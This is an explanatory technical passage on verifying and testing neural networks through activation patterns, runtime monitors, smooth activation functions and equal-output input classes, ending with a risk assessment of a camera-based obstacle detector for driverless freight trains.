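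One pattern came from a handwritten 1 that the network classified as a 2. Gopinath and colleagues found a box of pixel values inside this pattern's class. A developer can draw any number of new images from the box, and the network will classify them all as a 2 as well. A class whose inputs are all misclassified is useful for finding the cause of a fault and for retraining.

### One pattern for each digit

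Verifiers usually prove that a prediction stays the same within a small distance of a labelled image. Geng, Le and colleagues found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that such proofs almost never apply to new images. In the 2021 verification competition, the largest change allowed to any pixel was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so neighbourhoods of this size around the training images covered none of the test images.

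They propose specifying each digit with a partial pattern instead. The pattern for 7, for example, includes every unit that has the same state for at least a chosen share of the training images of 7. The lower this share, the more units the pattern fixes and the fewer images match it. The table shows their counts summed over the ten digits and 10,000 test images.

| Agreement required | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
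|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

For the pattern for 1 at 99 per cent agreement, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible matching input as a 1. This pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84 per cent. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can match the patterns of two digits. At 100 per cent agreement, the pattern for 1 matches 99 per cent of those test images, but the proof fails. Even among images within 0.2 of one particular 1, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong answers.

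These proofs establish only the network's output, which may differ from the digit in the image. Geng and colleagues print a test image labelled 7 that matches a verified pattern for 1. Their counts for the 99 per cent pattern include no such image, so the example may come from a second, deeper network in their study. They regard such images as a problem with the dataset, because people also find them hard to tell from the other digit. They may be right, but the proof cannot settle this, so someone has to look at the image to check.

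The method did less well on CIFAR-10, where no unit pattern held for all the training images of a class. Geng and colleagues therefore proved predictions only for inputs that match a pattern and lie near a given image. They chose seven images for which the verifier had already found a nearby misclassification. They could rule out one particular wrong class for three of them, at ten times the usual distance and with 90 per cent agreement.

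Many of the units in these patterns are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) free one unit at a time and keep it free if Marabou can still complete the proof within five minutes. They report results for three digits on a four-layer network with 256 units per layer.

| Digit | Units fixed before | Test images matched before | Units fixed after | Test images matched after |
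|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

This is the closest that activation patterns have come to the few large classes that testers want. However, a pattern in this work also counts as proved if the proof covers only the matching inputs near a reference image, so the percentages are an upper limit on the share of test images with a proved prediction. The starting figure for the digit 1 is also lower than the 84 per cent in the earlier work, although the agreement threshold is the same.

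The search is slow because it calls the verifier once for each unit in the original pattern. A faster version frees random groups of units and needs only about 30 calls, but its patterns match around 93 or 94 per cent of the test images. Geng and colleagues could only estimate the patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 units in the layers they examined, because no verifier can handle a network of that size.

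A single pattern per answer may also cover less than half of the inputs with that answer. Geng and colleagues plotted the area where ACAS Xu advises "weak left" during a head-on encounter. A pattern learned from the whole area covered 26 per cent of it, and leaving unnecessary units unconstrained raised this to 32 per cent. A tester would need other classes, or individual tests, for the remaining two thirds.

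After retraining, developers must also learn and prove the patterns again. For networks that control computer systems, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives specifications from established algorithms for the same task. According to the paper, these specifications can apply to more than one network, and engineers can check them against what they know of the task.

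### Flagging unfamiliar patterns

A pattern can be useful without a proof if a program checks it while the network runs. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record the patterns of one layer for the training images of each class. When the network classifies a new image, their monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern isn't in the set recorded for the predicted class.

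A monitor that stored the full activation pattern across all units would raise an alarm for almost every new image, because nearly all of them land in new regions. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by monitoring only one layer and by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units. With 40 monitored units, each stored pattern covers 41 accepted patterns if one difference is allowed, and 821 if two are allowed.

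They store these sets as binary decision diagrams, graphs that save space by merging the parts that many patterns share. This works for up to about 200 units. In a larger layer, they monitor only the units with the most influence on the predicted class. If the layer comes directly before the output, that influence is the weight connecting the unit to the class.

A monitor's tolerance determines how many mistakes it misses and how many false alarms it raises. The MNIST counts of Geng and colleagues give some idea of this trade-off, although their patterns differ from those that Cheng and colleagues store. A monitor that accepted only images with the 99 per cent pattern of the predicted digit would flag at least 2,161 of the 10,000 test images. If the network misclassified 2 per cent of the images, at least nine in ten of these alarms would be false.

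An alarm means only that there was no similar training example, and the network's output may still be right. The network can also misclassify an image without triggering an alarm, since the image's pattern may be a familiar one. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) addresses this second problem by also recording the patterns of inputs that the network got wrong. A new input can then resemble inputs the network got right, inputs it got wrong, both or neither.

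Other monitors change what they record about each unit. According to *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), some store the lowest and highest values that each unit reached on the training data, and others use the unit's average rather than zero as the threshold between on and off. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a later version that uses a chosen percentile as the threshold, and reports that it achieved state-of-the-art results in detecting inputs unlike the training data. These thresholds no longer coincide with the borders of activation regions, so the better monitors no longer divide inputs where the ReLUs do.

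Patterns may also help against deliberate attacks. Geng, Wang and colleagues took images that matched VGG-19's pattern for their class and made 100 adversarial versions of each, none of which matched the pattern. But the standard attacks they used aim only to change the prediction. An attacker who knew about the check could try to preserve the pattern as well, and only a proof could rule out success. The patterns also matched only about 40 per cent of the training images in their classes, so a monitor based on them would reject many ordinary images.

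### Looking for meaning in clusters

All these methods start from the network's predictions or from labels, so their classes can only be as meaningful as answers like "clear of conflict" or "7". In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black and colleagues looked for meanings that nobody had specified in advance, using the activity inside InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2, a language model. Single units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things, but when the researchers clustered similar activation patterns, each cluster tended to have a single recognisable theme. They also found that region borders lie more densely between inputs that differ in meaning.

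The meaning belongs to a neighbourhood of many regions rather than to any single one, as with the similar patterns of same-class images. For a tester, a shared theme is also weaker than a uniform output, because a person decides whether the examples in a cluster belong together, and no proof rules out an unseen member that the network treats differently.

To look for meaning in their VGG-19 patterns, Geng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. The maps hardly changed when they removed all the units outside the pattern from this calculation. When they used the pattern of a different class, the maps highlighted other parts of the image. This suggests that the selected units carry much of the information behind the prediction, but Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual units to future work.

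### Smooth units and attention

GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies a unit's sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The output has the same sign as z, so we can still write down a list of ones and zeros. Any rule that gives each input exactly one list divides the inputs into equivalence classes. Lewandowski and colleagues state that such lists partition the inputs if the activation function is monotonic, but they also do so for GELU, which is not monotonic because it falls to about −0.17 before rising again.

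Unlike a ReLU, a GELU has no exact affine formula on each side of zero. Two tests on the active side of a ReLU determine its output everywhere on that side. A GELU outputs 0.84 at z = 1 and 1.95 at z = 2, but the straight line through these points gives −0.16 at z = 0.1, where the true output is 0.05. An affine formula is a good approximation when every unit's sum is far from zero. For example, a GELU outputs 2.996 at z = 3. But in a large network most inputs are close to some border, where the approximation is worst.

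The classes also have more complicated shapes. Borders in the first layer are still hyperplanes, but those in later layers can curve, and a class can consist of separate pieces. Suppose one unit outputs GELU(x) and feeds a second unit whose sum is GELU(x) + 0.1. At x = −2 and x = −0.1, the first unit is negative and the second is positive, but at x = −1 both are negative. This can't happen with ReLUs, because inputs with the same activation pattern always form a convex set. Linear programs therefore can't describe these classes exactly, and a search that crosses from one face to the next could miss a separate piece.

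SwiGLU, a unit common in recent language models, causes a further problem. It computes two sums, u and v, and multiplies v by a smooth function of u that has the same sign as u. The output is therefore positive when u and v are both positive or both negative. Lewandowski and colleagues record the sign of the output, so their patterns don't distinguish these two cases. Recording the signs of u and v separately would distinguish them, but would also create more classes. They have not yet tested their extension on networks with smooth units.

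Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax is not piecewise linear, as Huchette and colleagues note. This hardly matters at the end of a classifier, because softmax never changes which score is highest. Gopinath and colleagues leave it out and analyse the scores.

In the attention layers of a language model, however, softmax comes in the middle of the computation. An attention layer scores how relevant each earlier word is, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average information from those words. With two words, if one scores 0, 1 or 2 higher than the other, its weight is 0.50, 0.73 or 0.88. The weight changes smoothly and never switches on or off. Even if all the other units were ReLUs with fixed states, the output would not be an affine function of the input.

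These changes affect some of the methods more than others. A monitor needs only a list of states, so it can work with any kind of unit. Geng, Wang and colleagues say that their way of learning patterns also applies to other activation functions, although they tested it only on ReLUs. To prove that every input with a given pattern gets the same answer, a verifier would have to put upper and lower bounds on the smooth functions. Such a proof can succeed without exact formulas, but if the bounds are too loose, it may fail even when all those inputs do get the same answer.

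## A train obstacle detector tested through classes of equal output

Activation patterns group inputs by what happens inside a network. We can also group inputs by the network's output, which also works for networks with smooth units. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes testing an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains with such classes. All inputs in a class produce the same output, which an activation region doesn't guarantee.

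### The detector and the standards

The trains have grade of automation (GoA) 4, so they run without a driver or other staff on board. They would use ordinary European tracks, where people, animals, cars and fallen trees can get in the way. Signalling already keeps trains apart, so the detector only has to find unexpected objects. Gleirscher and colleagues limit the speed to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable published failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains.

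Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a convolutional neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The full detector combines three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. Hardware faults aside, the detector therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

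The European railway standards EN 50128 and EN 50129 cover the conventional parts of the train's control system but not machine learning. EN 50129 also accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, whereas a network's errors are systematic. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore apply ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, to the detector. That standard sets no numerical limit, so they adopt the limit for safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four levels. It allows at most 10^-7 missed obstacles per hour, or one every ten million hours.

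### Following a constant output

Two inputs belong to the same class if the network's output stays constant along some path between them. Inputs with equal outputs can therefore be in different classes. For example, the three-unit network from the first section outputs 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1, but every path between these points passes through x = 0, where the output is 0.

Inside one activation region, the output is Ax + b, so a step v changes it by Av. The step preserves the output when Av = 0, which means v is in the null space of A. In the strip of the six-neuron network, A is the row (16, −16), and its null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1).

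Starting from (1, 1.5), where the output is 16, we can move in this direction to the edge of the strip at (1.75, 2.25). Beyond it, all six units are active and the output is 88 − 32x₂, so the class continues horizontally to (2.25, 2.25). It then follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 4.5 through a third region. The alarm's decision boundary, where the output is 12, is another such class. In the eight regions with zero output, A is zero and every direction preserves the output, so these regions together form one two-dimensional class.

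A series of papers describes these classes with a singular Riemannian metric. This metric measures the length of a small step by how much the output changes, and it is singular because some steps have length zero. A path made entirely of such steps is a null curve. The squared length of a step v is vᵀAᵀAv, so a computer can find the null directions as the eigenvectors of AᵀA with eigenvalue 0. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022) proves that all inputs in a class have the same output. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) gives algorithms for tracing one-dimensional classes and for finding all inputs whose output lies in a given interval.

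Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extend the method to ReLU and convolutional networks. They claim that each class in a ReLU network lies within a single region, but the bent line above is a counterexample. The claim holds for the outputs of a single layer, because a unit that switches on changes its own output from zero to a positive number. But in a deeper network, later layers can cancel that change, as they do where our class leaves the strip.

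Gleirscher and colleagues' theorem for deep networks excludes the inputs where the network is not differentiable, which cuts every class at the borders between linear regions. A tester would then have at least as many classes to cover as there are linear regions. They avoid these cuts by replacing the ReLUs with smooth approximations such as GELU.

### A random walk through images of a zero

Benfenati and Marta tried the method on a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 98 per cent accuracy. They put the dimension of each class at 774, which is 784 pixels minus ten output probabilities. Covering that many dimensions with a grid is infeasible, because ten rounds of their grid construction would produce 2^7740 images.

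Their algorithm, SiMEC, takes a random walk instead. At each image it computes the null directions and takes a small step along a random combination of them. They ran it for 1,000 steps from an image of a zero, and the network classified the resulting images as zeros with a probability of 99.78114 per cent. A walk from a five kept the probability at 99.63834 per cent. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, moves in directions that change the output. In 1,000 steps it turned a four into an image that the network classified as a nine with a probability of about 70 per cent.

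These walks show that a computer can generate members of a class for small images. Larger images need not be a problem when the network has a single output, because the null directions are then those perpendicular to the gradient, and standard software computes the gradient quickly.

Counting the classes is much harder. A walk visits only a tiny part of one class, so we can't use it to tell where the class ends or to prove that two images belong to different classes, since they may be connected by a path that the walk didn't follow. Numerical errors can also move the walk into neighbouring classes. Benfenati and Marta describe a check for crossing region borders, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so they suggest omitting it in high dimensions.

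### Looking for an undiscovered class

Gleirscher and colleagues scale the network's output to between 0 and 1, where exactly 1 means "obstacle" and anything lower means "no obstacle". Their classes include only images with output 1. Otherwise there would be infinitely many classes, because each different output would have its own.

However, the restriction makes the classes harder to trace. Since 1 is the highest possible output, the gradient of a smooth network is zero wherever the output is 1. Every direction therefore looks like a null direction, and the calculation doesn't show where the class ends. Benfenati and Marta's theorems also exclude inputs with a zero gradient.

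Suppose that a developer has nevertheless found all the classes, c₁ to c_ℓ. An ideal network would put every real obstacle into one of them. The tests look for a further set u of obstacles that the network mistakes for clear track:

1. Draw images at random from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every known class has appeared at least once. If a substantial number of images fit no class, retrain the network, calculate the new classes and start again.
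2. Repeat such runs to estimate the probability of each class and the number of draws that will cover all of them with high probability.
3. Assume that u exists and that an obstacle falls into it with probability p_u. Calculate how many runs would be needed to hit u as well, and carry them out.
4. If no image falls into u, conclude with the chosen level of confidence that the list of classes is complete.

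The calculation is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon. If the classes have probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓx))] dx.

With ten equally likely classes, it takes about 29 random draws on average to hit every class. If there is also a hidden class with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average rises to about 10,000 draws, and a 95 per cent chance of hitting the hidden class requires about 30,000.

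This method needs as many images as simply counting errors in a random sample, although Gleirscher and colleagues propose it because counting takes too many images when errors are rare. Every image in the database shows an obstacle, so an image falls outside the known classes exactly when the network reports a clear track, which a tester can notice without knowing any of the classes. If the network detects the obstacle in all of 30,000 random images, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000.

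Knowing the classes would still let a tester check that the sample includes every kind of image the network recognises as an obstacle. This check is practical only if there are few classes. With a million equally likely classes, it would take an average of about 14 million images to include each class at least once.

Like Cantone, Gleirscher and colleagues define a class for the conventional channel as all images that follow the same path through the software. They assume that these images get the same result, but a shared path does not guarantee this.

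They expect the tests to take considerable effort and leave a detailed estimate of it to later work. To avoid repeated retraining, they recommend searching for adversarial examples first, using the kind of coverage tests that Sun and colleagues modelled on MC/DC.

### Assumed error rates, calculated hazard rates

Gleirscher and colleagues assumed an error rate for each channel and calculated how often the whole detector would miss an obstacle. They did not train a network, calculate its classes or run these tests.

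| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the neural network misses an obstacle | 0.04 | Assumed |
| Chance that the conventional channel misses it | 0.04 | Assumed |
| Obstacles or degraded images | 2 per day | Assumed |
| Chance that one module misses an obstacle | 0.0016 | Calculated |
| Hazard rate of one module | 1.3 × 10^-4 per hour | Calculated |
| Hazard rate of three modules | 3.4 × 10^-10 per hour | Calculated |

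The paper gives 6 × 10^-5 for the hazard rate of one module, but its own figures multiply to 1.3 × 10^-4. The error doesn't affect the result for three modules, which is almost 300 times better than the limit.

The error rates of 0.04 are loosely based on published results, which suggest that neither channel can currently get below 0.02. In a longer report from later that year, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) use 0.05 for the network and say that railway experts found their estimates plausible.

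Gleirscher and colleagues combine the rates by modeling a module as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities or rates. Sensor and voter faults have very little effect, so a module's chance of missing an obstacle is essentially the product of its two channels' error rates. The team cubes this product for three modules.

Multiplying is correct only if the channels make their mistakes independently. To test this for two channels, Gleirscher and colleagues would run both on the same images and use an algorithm to identify the pixels essential to each decision. A chi-squared test would then show whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they were, the developers would have to retrain or redesign the network.

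This is a weak test of whether the channels miss the same obstacles, because two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a dark object at night. With two obstacles a day, if just one in a thousand escaped all six channels, the hazard rate would be at least 8 × 10^-5 per hour, more than 800 times the limit. The detector meets the limit only if no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 escapes. To show this directly with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 2.5 million random obstacle images with no joint misses. The study's claim that such a detector is "already certifiable today" therefore depends on the assumption that joint misses are this rare, which would be very expensive to check.

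### Same output, different correct answers

Even if a developer could list the classes, they would share a weakness with partial activation patterns. The network gives the same answer for every input in a class, but that answer may be right for some inputs and wrong for others. In the six-neuron network, a path with a constant output of 8 runs from (0, 1) through (1.5, 2.5) to (2, 2.5). The alarm is silent at both ends, which is correct at (0, 1) but wrong at (2, 2.5).

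If we treat the alarm's decision as the output, the 20 activation regions are replaced by two classes, "alarm" and "no alarm". Every input in the "alarm" class passes, but the "no alarm" class contains both passes and failures. Two tests would cover both classes but could easily miss the fault.

The same can happen with images. A path of constant output could lead from a picture of a car on the track to one of a harmless shadow that the network also classifies as an obstacle. Benfenati and Marta mention an algorithm, Level Set Traversal, that constructs a straight path between two images with the same predicted label. If many images can be joined like this without changing the output, the classes may be few but contain very different images.

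Peleska and colleagues define their classes more strictly, separating images by obstacle type as well as by whether the network classifies them correctly. One class might contain cars and people the network identifies correctly, and another might contain cars and people it misses. There are also separate classes for images it assigns to the wrong obstacle type and for clear tracks it reports as blocked. They say they have an effective method for finding the classes, which uses ordinary calculus for piecewise differentiable functions.

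Classes with this property would give testers what they need, since either every image in a class would pass or every image would fail. But these are the perfect classes that Hamlet and Taylor described, and testers cannot identify them from the weights alone. Someone has to label the images, and correct labels for a sample do not guarantee that the rest of the class is correct. Peleska and colleagues call identifying the classes problematic because people and networks often divide images differently.

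Their test plan also accounts for undiscovered classes by adding p_u to the estimated chance of a missed obstacle, as if the network missed every obstacle in them. This estimate is conservative as long as the database represents the obstacles trains will meet. The report comes from an Airbus-led project, and Peleska and colleagues expect to apply the results to aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically.
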